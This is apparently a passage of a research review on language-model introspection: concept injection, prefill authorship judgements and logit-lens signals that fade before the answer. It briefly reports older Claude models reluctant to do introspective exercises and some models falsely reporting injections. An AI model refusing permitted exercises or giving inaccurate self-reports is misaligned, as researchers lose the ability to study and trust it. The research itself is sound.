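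The same problem could affect authorship verdicts. If injecting "bread" makes a sentence seem to be about bread, Claude might also say that another assistant had meant to answer "bread". To test whether Claude's verdict depends on the reply being its own, one could ask it about another assistant's reply, using the same injection and a prompt of the same length.

Lederman and Mahowald also checked whether injections made the models agree with false statements. The models rarely did so for ordinary factual questions, but did so more often when the question resembled the main experiment. With one setting, Qwen said in 29% of coherent answers that it could feel hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. It reported an injection into itself more often than either of these. Still, a control that uses only ordinary questions can miss a bias that depends on how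 the experimenter frames the task.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the model's "Ok" reply to the instructions with a surprising word, such as "Bread", so that the model appeared to have written it. Without an injection, neither Qwen nor Llama ever reported an injected thought, so an odd word in their own turn was not enough to prompt such a report. However, the researchers didn't ask the models whether they had written the word.

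When the researchers also injected the matching concept, the odd word helped the models name the concept more than it helped them notice the injection. The models seemed to detect that something had changed without identifying what, and Qwen guessed "apple" in about three quarters of its wrong answers. Lindsey's authorship result needs a more specific mechanism, because a detector that responded equally to any injection could not make Claude accept "bread" more readily after a vector for bread than after one for a random word.

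### Signals that weaken before the answer

A model's final answer can also omit information that was available a few layers earlier. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only during the first turn of a conversation. When they asked, without further explanation, whether anyone had injected a concept, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from just 0.2% to 0.3%, so the model's answers gave almost no sign of detecting it.

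The logit lens, however, showed a difference between injected and ordinary trials. The researchers had steered layers 21 to 42 of the model's 64, and the difference appeared from about layer 48. It was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection, and it weakened sharply in the last two or three layers. Information about which concept they had injected followed a similar pattern.

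Lederman and Mahowald found much the same in their two larger models. When the model denied that there had been an injection, "yes" was often 10 to 1,000 times as likely relative to "no" in the middle layers as it was without an injection, but the last layers reduced this advantage. Injections tended to favour "no" on ordinary questions whose answer was "no", so the pattern was not just a general push towards "yes".

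The logit lens shows an unfinished calculation, so a high probability of "yes" at layer 60 may be a poor guess that later layers correct, rather than a conclusion that the model then conceals. The difference between injected and ordinary trials is more meaningful because it shows that the information was present.

Post-training may be one reason that the information has so little effect on the answer. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to do introspective exercises, and that versions trained to avoid refusals did better, although some also reported many injections that hadn't happened. The prompt also matters, but its effect varies by model. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave Qwen a document explaining how a model might detect an injection, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection but only to 0.8% without one. The same document reduced Llama-3.3-70B's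 accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

These studies all traced reports of injected concepts rather than judgements about inserted text. The same thing could be happening in the open models that accepted nearly every insertion in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. The logit lens would suit that study's question well, because the model had to answer immediately with "me" or "not me". Researchers could compare the probabilities of the two answers at each layer, for genuine and inserted text. If "not me" became more likely in the middle layers, they could check whether its probability rose with the text's surprisal, and whether altering the surprise directions removed the increase.
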